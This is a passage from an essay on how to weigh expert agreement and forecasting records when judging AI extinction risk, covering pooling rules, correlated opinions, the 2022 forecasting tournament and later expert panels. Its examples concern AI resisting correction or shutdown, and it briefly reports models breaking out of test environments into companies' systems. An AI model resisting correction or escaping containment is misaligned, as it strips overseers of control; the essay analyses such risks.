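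One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested asking whether the concerned group trusts theoretical arguments on most subjects or only on AI. If the group trusts them only on AI, it may be making an exception for a conclusion it already holds. Another commenter was more charitable, and said that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory because the past contains no examples. That explains why the group argues from theory, but it doesn't make the arguments more reliable.

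People who disagree about how to weigh the present evidence can still agree on what future evidence would mean. The sceptics promise to take a demonstration of dangerous abilities seriously, which is a form of conciliation even though it leaves their current estimate at 0.1%. The promise is most useful if they write down in advance what would count as such a demonstration, because a person who thinks AI is harmless may otherwise dismiss almost any result as a technicality.

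The two sides may also agree on what to do. One sceptic in the study said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance call for the same policy, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". That is true of any reliable precaution whose downsides are less than a hundredth as bad as the harm it would prevent. A precaution with downsides a tenth as bad as the harm would be justified at 25% but not at 1%, so the two sides would have to return to arguing about the probability.

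## Finding that someone else holds the same view

If a competent person's disagreement is a reason to become less confident, their agreement should often be a reason to become more confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this only if the other person is more confident than the reader was before learning their opinion. By that standard, a reader who is 70% confident that a general AI will resist correction has no reason to change their confidence after meeting someone else who is also at 70%. Averaging the two numbers also leaves the reader at 70%.

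### Why two people at 70% may both need to move up

Upco, which multiplies people's odds, gives a higher answer. Each person's odds are 7/3, so the combined odds are 49/9, or a credence of about 84%. Easwaran and colleagues call it "synergy" when the combined credence lies outside the range of the individual ones, as it does here.

Two people who hold the same view can reasonably become more confident after talking than either was alone. Suppose both started at 50% and then ran separate experiments, each of which multiplied the odds by 7/3. Each would be at 70%, having seen only half of the evidence. Anyone who had seen both sets of results would be at 84%.

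Easwaran and colleagues argue that a good rule must allow synergy. In one of their examples, two people who watched a horse race are each 80% confident that horse A won. If the second person is more likely to say "80%" when A has won than when A has lost, then hearing "80%" is evidence that A won, however confident the first person already was. Averaging leaves both at 80% despite this evidence, while upco raises them to 94%.

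Christensen also describes synergy when he remarks that someone at 92% should probably become more confident on meeting a peer at 91%. In his similar example, two equally qualified doctors separately work out the same dose of a drug, and one is 97% sure of it and the other 96%. Applied to the doctors' figures, Upco gives just over 99.8%.

The effect depends on where the two people started, because the full formula divides by the starting odds. If both started at 20%, learning that they now agree at 70% should raise both to about 96%. If they started at 70%, neither has found evidence that shifts the odds, so they should stay there. If they started at 90%, each has found evidence against the claim, and their agreement should lower both to about 38%.

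### When both have read the same book

If both people started at 50% and reached 70% by reading the same book, they should stay at about 70%. Upco would give 84% because it counts the book's evidence twice.

The second person's agreement may still help a little, as a check on how the first person read the book. Suppose again that the book supports either 75% or 5%, so that a reader at 70% is about 93% sure of the higher figure. If someone else reads the book separately and also reaches 70%, the odds on the higher figure rise from 13 to 1 to 169 to 1, and the first reader's credence in the claim rises to just under 75%. Further agreement can't raise it above 75%, because even a perfect reading of the book supports no more than that.

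*Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining people's evidence directly and subtracting the evidence they share. Suppose two researchers are estimating how likely the next model they test is to resist retraining. Each has watched ten tests in which seven models resisted and has no other evidence, so both say 70%. The right combined estimate depends on which tests they both watched.

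| Tests that both watched | Different tests in total | Models that resisted | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All ten | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Only the seven in which the model resisted | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| Only the three in which the model gave way | 17 | 14 | 82% |

Agreement can lower an estimate of the risk if the evidence for the risk is the part that people share. This could easily happen with AI, since a striking demonstration of a model resisting correction gets far more attention than a test in which nothing happened.

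There is no synergy in the top row, even though the researchers watched completely different tests, because they are estimating a frequency. With twenty tests instead of ten, the estimate of 70% is more secure, so further results would move it less, but it is no higher. Synergy is appropriate when people have separate evidence about a single fact, such as which horse won.

### Copies and independent methods

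Mulligan's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* describes three professional gamblers who pick winners equally often. Two of them judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system based on past results. All three are 80% confident in the same horse. Either of the first two should learn almost nothing from the other's agreement, but a good deal from the third's. Upco, however, raises the gambler's confidence to 94% in both cases.

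Mulligan thinks this failure makes upco "useless for real-world use", because people's opinions are rarely fully independent. Jurors hear the same testimony, weather forecasters look at the same radar, and philosophers learn from the same teachers. Easwaran and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving linked opinions less weight. If five people's opinions are worth only three independent ones, each should get a weight of 3/5. Mulligan objects that the same weights also have to express how competent people are. Mulligan adds that a weight above 1 can carry someone past the expert's own credence, but linked opinions need weights below 1.

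The harder problem is choosing the weights, and Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula will do. A standard result in statistics gives a rough answer. Suppose n people started at 50% and now share the same credence, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Then

combined odds = (shared odds)^(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

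The formula is exact only under simple assumptions, including that every pair of people is equally correlated, but it shows how much dependence matters.

| Number of people at 70% | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 80% | 76% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 91% | 80% | 70% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 98% | 84% | 70% |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred people who agree provide about as much evidence as two independent people. So a reader who has heard from several members of a group can usually learn more from one outsider than from dozens more members.

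### How opinions come to be linked

The simplest link between two people's opinions is that both read the same book. Shared training is harder to notice, because people who learned from the same teachers can make the same mistake even when they study different evidence. If a generation of researchers learned to think of AI systems as agents that maximise something, they may all misjudge systems that work differently. Researchers who all learned to think of AI as software could all make the opposite mistake.

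People also copy one another, often without meaning to. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people who are each 60% confident in a claim confer, and both correctly move to 69%. If a third person at 80% then multiplies their own odds by the odds from both reports, they count each of the first two people twice and reach 95% instead of 90%. Giving each report half weight corrects the error, but only someone who knows about the earlier conversation would think to do so.

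People join groups that they already agree with. Even if the members formed their opinions independently, the group would be unanimous whether or not the view was true, because the people who rejected it went elsewhere. If a hundred people work at an organisation devoted to AI risk and all of them are worried, the reader learns little from their agreement. The number of people who considered the same arguments and decided not to apply would be much more informative.

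### Majorities and followers

The French mathematician Condorcet proved the best-known theorem about the value of agreement in 1785. In his theorem, a group votes on a yes-or-no question, each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the members' errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right then approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven and 98% in a group of 101.

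The theorem also implies that a majority is less reliable than its members when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If 101 people are each independently right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. If all 101 take their answer from one book that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time.

On Condorcet's assumptions, the strength of the evidence depends only on how many more people are on one side than on the other. Easwaran and colleagues point out that if each person is right 80% of the time, ten people who agree unanimously provide exactly as much evidence as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. Most people find this hard to believe, and in practice they would be right to hesitate. If 2,010 people really were that reliable and independent, about 1,600 of them would be on the correct side, so a vote of 1,010 to 1,000 strongly suggests that they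 are not.

In his essay on choosing between experts, Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a layperson knows the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement adds no evidence, because the follower would have agreed just as readily if the guru had been wrong. Goldman argues that agreement from more people adds evidence only if they had some independent ability to tell true claims from false ones.

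Lackey argues that dependent agreement often does count. People who rely on someone else's opinion are seldom as passive as the guru's followers. They may have chosen that source for good reasons, compared it with others and watched for signs of error.

Goldman's test is compatible with her point. Suppose a student accepts 95% of a teacher's true claims but only 60% of the false ones. If a reader is 70% confident in a claim after hearing it from the teacher, learning that the student agrees should raise that confidence to about 79%. So before counting a follower's agreement as further evidence, a reader should ask how often that person has rejected something the leader said.

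### Looking for someone who agrees

People who hold an unusual view often look for an author who shares it, and are reassured when they find one. Suppose 40% of the people who write about AI would hold the reader's view if it were true, and 10% if it were false. If the reader asks one author at random and that author agrees, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the reader's credence should rise from 70% to 90%. But if the reader searches through fifty authors for one who agrees, the search is more than 99% likely to succeed even if the view is false, so learning only that it succeeded should leave the reader's credence at 70%.

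The authors who disagreed before the reader found one who agreed are evidence too. If the first five rejected the view and the sixth accepted it, the reader's confidence should drop to about 55%, assuming the authors reached their views independently. A reader who remembers only the sixth might think 90% is justified. Typing the view itself into a search engine makes this mistake even easier, because the results leave out most authors who disagree.

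Agreement is better evidence when the reader wasn't looking for it. A reader who comes across the same view in a paper on another subject did not choose the paper because it agreed. But the match may be less accidental than it feels. A friend who knows the reader's opinions may have recommended the paper, and people tend to remember a surprising match and forget the many papers without one.

It also matters whether the author gives the same reasons. A reader might work out alone that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, and then find the same argument in print. The match is some reassurance that the reasoning contains no silly mistake. An author who reached the same conclusion from experiments on real models would provide more new evidence, as the gambler with the mathematical system did. If two people share an argument down to its details, they may both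 have absorbed it from the same place, even if neither remembers doing so.

Finding that a view is old can count against it. A reader may have reached 70% partly by assuming that experts disagreed because they hadn't seen the argument. If someone published the argument ten years ago and most experts have read it, that assumption is wrong. The reader should then look for replies to the argument before counting the earlier author's agreement as support.

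### A colleague's endorsement and an opponent's concession

Mulligan prefers a different rule to upco, which comes from the statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish. For one other person, it is

new credence = own credence + weight × (what the person says − what one expected them to say)

How much weight to give someone's agreement depends on how much independent insight they have. An opinion that exactly matches what one expected is no reason to change one's confidence. In Mulligan's example, someone is 80% confident that a tax rise on the rich is just, and expects a conservative colleague to think it unjust. If the colleague calls it unjust, the person's confidence should stay the same, but if the colleague unexpectedly calls it just, the person has a reason to become more confident.

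Suppose the reader at 70% expects a safety researcher to say 70% and an engineer to say 20%. The reader gives each a weight of 0.3, meaning that their estimate moves by 0.3 times the difference between the actual and expected answers. If both say 70%, the safety researcher's answer doesn't change the reader's estimate, while the engineer's alone raises it to 85%. This rule is consistent with the conservation of expected evidence, since upward and downward surprises must balance on average. Readers should be wary of using it to dismiss every critic as predictable, because they can discount disagreement they expected only if they took it into account when arriving at 70%.

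*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, written by a doctoral student, gives a lot of weight to sceptics' concessions. But the student would hardly change their mind on hearing that someone at MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, agreed with him.

Some invented figures illustrate how much it matters who agrees. Suppose a reader is 70% confident in a claim. A close colleague of a well-known pessimist would endorse it 95% of the time if it were true and 85% of the time if it were false, so an endorsement should raise the reader's confidence only to about 72%. A prominent sceptic would concede the claim 20% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Starting again from 70%, the sceptic's concession should raise the reader's confidence to about 90%, and a failure to concede should lower it to about 66%.

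Concessions usually cover less than the whole claim. A sceptic may grant that a capable AI would have a reason to avoid being switched off, but still think that developers will notice and fix the problem. The reader should raise the probability of only the granted premise. The student also inferred some concessions that sceptics had not stated, and it is easy to infer agreement that a sceptic would deny. Sceptics also sometimes accept a premise only for the sake of argument.

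*Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher with over fifteen years in the field, offers a fuller kind of agreement. The researcher had expected language models to follow earlier AI techniques, which seemed mysterious at first but turned out to be limited and plainly harmless. The researcher still grants that the models need far more data than people do and learn only superficially after training, but no longer thinks these weaknesses offer much protection. Because the researcher accepts some of the critics' main points, the change of mind is harder to attribute to enthusiasm for the technology or ignorance of the objections. But the researcher was never a sceptic about AI in general, having always believed that some computational processes could lead to humanity's end and doubted only that language models were among them.

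### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, note that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in AI.

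The signatures of Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever should not count as three independent opinions, because Sutskever was Hinton's doctoral student, and Hinton and Bengio spent decades developing the same methods. But all three had a reason to resist the conclusion, since the danger comes from their own life's work. Hinton's former colleagues also don't all agree with him, as the followers of Goldman's guru do with theirs. Yann LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory early in his career and dismisses the danger.

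The statement lists the people who signed it but not those who read it and declined, so it is a poor guide to how common the view is. Like the AI company employees' statement of July 2026, it is also worded so that people with very different estimates of extinction risk can sign it, even someone whose estimate is 2%. According to Bensinger and colleagues, Hinton has called a 10% chance within 20 years a reasonable number, and has also said he actually thinks the risk is above 50%.

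Bensinger and colleagues, most of whom work at MIRI, quote the statement and then give a much stronger view of their own. They expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. The signatures support taking the risk seriously but are little evidence for MIRI's estimate of its size.

### The endorsements of September 2026

When Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, two of the company's current researchers publicly supported his warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more worried.

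Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presents nine experts who gave such warnings, and describes Coxon's post as prompting others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak up. Such a list comes from searching for people who agree, so it would have left out colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong. Those colleagues also had less reason to post.

Coxon prompted the posts, but that doesn't mean he caused the opinions in them. Hubinger and Marks both work on making AI safe and had probably been worried for years. Their agreement is therefore unsurprising, so by Mulligan's rule it should change a well-informed reader's view very little. Their willingness to agree publicly while still employed at Anthropic is better evidence that they are sincere than that they are correct.

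They also share an employer that has long attracted people who worry about AI, and they share much of their evidence. Marks pointed to recent cases in which models from several developers broke out of test environments and into real companies' systems. A reader who has already raised their estimate because of those break-ins shouldn't raise it again because Marks did the same. Marks's remark about senior employees could be stronger evidence than another endorsement, because it describes people who didn't post. But it is one employee's impression, and people who take the risk seriously may be more likely to be promoted at a company that also takes it seriously.

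Paul Christiano, writing from outside Anthropic, sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and doubts that the industry is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He gives his own reasons, including the recent pace of progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. One might also expect someone joining a company's board to sound more reassuring.

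Even so, Christiano has ties to the others. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, says he led alignment research at OpenAI before heading AI safety at a US government institute. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, notes that he wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016 with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and is now its chief executive. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that, a few days after Coxon's post, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Amodei had a commercial reason to say otherwise, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But he and Christiano have been thinking about the same problem, partly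 together, for at least ten years.

A reader should also check which claim these people agree with. Hubinger's figure is a lower bound on the chance of extinction within ten years, whereas the reader's 70% is the chance that a general AI will resist correction. The two figures are compatible, but someone could also accept Hubinger's and put the chance of resistance at 30%. A reader who takes "Hubinger agrees with me" as support for 70% is treating two different claims as the same.

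People trained in another field are less likely to share the laboratories' blind spots. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall (2026) reports that security experts argue the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Their agreement that the incidents are serious therefore deserves more weight than another post from inside Anthropic, but it gives much less support to the fear of extinction.

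## How well calibrated experts' forecasts about AI have been

Anyone who updates on an expert's opinion must assume how often the expert is right. The earlier examples mostly used 80%, which was a guess. A record of past forecasts can provide a measured rate instead, and researchers have been building one for AI since 2022.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Being well calibrated doesn't take much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. Someone who says 80% on two days out of seven and 10% on the other five is also perfectly calibrated if it rains at those rates, but their forecasts are much more useful.

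The Brier score rewards both calibration and knowledge. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives 90% to one event, 70% to another and 20% to a third, and only the first happens, the differences are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Their squares are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, so the score is 0.18, and most of it comes from the 70% forecast.

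Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the rainy town, the person who always says 30% scores 0.21 and the better-informed one scores 0.11. Forecasters can also expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely should expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

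Forecasting tournaments use Brier scores to identify superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of volunteers and warns that tournament questions are much more clear-cut than most real problems.

An expert's track record can greatly change how much weight their opinion deserves. Suppose the expert who gives a 10% chance that a general AI will resist correction has also given 10% to a hundred other events, and thirty of them happened. The reader should then treat the expert's 10% as 30%. Under simple upco, a reader at 70% would fall to 50% instead of 21%.

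Very low probabilities are much harder to check. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events and none of them happens, the record looks perfect. But if each event really had a 3% chance, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them happened. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI often differ by a factor of three or more.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. About half were superforecasters. The rest were specialists, who typically worked on these subjects in universities, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

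Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online groups, where they discussed their forecasts and revised them. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members argued and revised their forecasts again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on this.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so for questions about years after 2030, they asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say and rewarded those who came closest. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

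In a summary written with the Institute, Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For 2050, the figures were 1.1% and 0.03%. These medians come from 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters, so the experts' figures are less reliable.

The groups disagreed less about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent the catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster could think extinction from AI very unlikely and still think too few people were working to prevent it.

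Neither group persuaded the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. If each group had given the other's median the same weight as its own, both would have arrived at about 1.7% using a simple average, or 1.1% using the geometric mean of the odds.

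Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants had been good Bayesians. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. I don't think this is strong evidence of bias, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would make the same kind of forecasts. But the worried participants also overestimated how worried other people were, which is harder to explain that way.

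Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the Institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten the details. Most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. These problems can't be the whole explanation, because the sceptics and worriers in the later adversarial collaboration talked by video for two months and barely changed their views either.

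The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. As Hadshar says, that may only show that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasting with each other.

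### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute described the main results in a newsletter post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

The questions on AI covered three standard tests. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The organisers also asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

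| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further out on all four.

Experts made larger errors than superforecasters when forecasting climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about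 AI and less accurate about climate technology.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and even the gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. Such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and unlikely events that don't happen, which many of the questions were about. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's errors partly cancelled.

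The Institute also checked whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero.

### How strongly four results favour the experts

Bayes' rule can turn the table into a likelihood ratio. If the experts' probabilities were the right ones, the MATH result was 2.3 times as likely as it was if the superforecasters' were right. If the four results are independent, their ratios multiply:

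2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

A reader who began with no idea which group to trust about AI progress should then be more than 98% confident that the experts are the group to trust.

The four results are almost certainly not independent. Large language models improved faster than nearly anyone expected, and a model that is much better at mathematics problems will usually be better at exams and reading too. If all four results reflect that one surprise, together they provide about as much evidence as a typical one of them. That gives a ratio of roughly 3, and the reader should be about 75% confident. If the results instead have a correlation of 0.5, the rough formula for people whose opinions are linked gives a ratio of about 5, which would make the reader 84% confident. I would use a ratio in this range. Todd's finding that AI experts also did better over a more recent period of 18 months is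 further evidence in the same direction.

Forecasters also didn't need to be very accurate to come closer than the superforecasters. Someone who had given each of the four results a 60% chance would have beaten the experts by the same 65 to 1. That forecast is easy to pick in hindsight, but it shows that the comparison supports preferring the experts to the superforecasters on AI progress, not adopting the experts' dates.

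### Why little of this carries over to extinction

To forecast whether AI will cause extinction, experts must predict both how capable AI will become and what very capable AI would do. Their track record shows only how well they predict capabilities.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if general AI arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the median forecast for extinction from AI had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts. Assuming general AI arrived by then, the medians rose to 1% and 6%. So even if the superforecasters were badly wrong about progress, fully correcting that mistake would still leave the experts' estimate six times as high as theirs, down from about nine. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous general AI would be once it arrived, which test scores haven't settled.

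The experts' better record on progress could still be weak evidence that they are better on extinction, if it reflects a general understanding of AI that also helps predict its dangers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that whichever group is better on progress is also better on extinction, and that the two are otherwise unrelated. Even with the full ratio of 65 to 1, a reader who started undecided should be only 55% confident that the experts are better on extinction (10% × 98% + 90% × 50%).

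The Institute's correlations near zero suggest that 10% is not too low. They don't prove that skill never carries over, because the test had only 38 questions, and only some of those were about AI. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that general AI exists. The experts gave that 9% and the superforecasters 1%, but it too is a question about progress rather than extinction. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction, and telling whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate would require the results of something like a hundred comparable dangers.

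### What experts have said since

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people for new forecasts every month. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and people who work on AI policy. The Institute found almost no systematic differences between these professions, although individuals disagreed widely.

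In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to rate how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Institute repeated the question in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the superforecasters, who had expected less from AI, moved about twice as far.

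On some questions, superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than experts do. Both groups think there is an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

The panel may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. The Institute asked the experts to forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of 2026 left, METR, which runs the test, reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

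The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, was about risk. The Institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The 2022 tournament used nearly the same definition of a catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives their estimates for scenarios in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI is a capable assistant, or rapid, so that AI matches the best humans at mental and physical work.

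| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament and LEAP drew on different groups of experts, so comparing their forecasts doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022. The tournament's figures come from 30 AI experts, while LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists. About 42% of the tournament's experts, across all fields, had also attended an effective altruism meeting.

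The panel's estimates are also far below those of some people inside the AI companies. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%, more than five times the chance the median LEAP expert gives to a much smaller catastrophe by 2050. For a reader who has heard mainly from worried insiders, this is evidence that people better informed than the reader disagree with those insiders, though few LEAP experts see what Hubinger sees at work.

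The panel's median expert gives a 62% chance, and its median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. People will be able to score these forecasts of smaller disasters, unlike forecasts of extinction.

### Answers that depend on the question

The Institute first announced that LEAP's experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the Institute had asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", at the end of 2030, as the best description of what had happened, not how likely rapid progress was.

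The two questions can have very different answers. A panelist might think there is a 30% chance of a leap so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody will. They would answer 30%, the same as their probability, if they gave the weighted average of the two outcomes, but 0% if they gave the more likely one. Another panelist might be sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". That 23% would be a share of the panel, not a probability. The Institute accepted the criticism and now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

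Earlier surveys had a similar problem. The results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much wording can matter. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain as a considered opinion about the future.

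The most extreme example comes from a survey of the public that the Institute ran alongside its tournament. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning. An Institute employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but expected it to be smaller for people who had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities.

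That is plausible, but a much smaller effect would still matter. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. If seeing such figures, or being asked for a percentage, tripled the experts' median to 3%, the true median would be 1%. So a reader shouldn't treat 2% and 3% as different opinions about extinction, though a difference between 0.1% and 10% is much more likely to reflect a real disagreement.

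### AI systems as forecasters

Readers can now also ask AI systems for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about economic data, conflicts, elections and other events. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often call for judgment about one-off events.

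The Institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and has extrapolated their performance since, which makes the comparison less direct. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that an earlier summary by the Institute left out nuance from the full report on when AI would overtake superforecasters. The company has an interest in the answer, but extrapolating human performance for two years is a real weakness.

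In September 2026 the Institute began publishing AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, reports the median forecast of four leading models. At launch, the median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is about three times the LEAP experts' estimate. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

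These four models' forecasts deserve some weight, but together they should count for less than one fully independent opinion. The models learned from much of the same text, including decades of argument about AI risk. Each model also searches the web and reads sources before it answers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), so it may well find the experts' estimates that the reader has already counted. The models' good record, like the superforecasters', comes from short-range questions. If accuracy on such questions does little to show which person to believe about extinction, the same is true for models.

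The models' forecasts are more useful for tracking change. AIRO runs every week with similar questions, so a sudden rise in the forecasts would suggest that something important had happened, even if they were consistently too high or too low.

### Whether an extinction probability means anything

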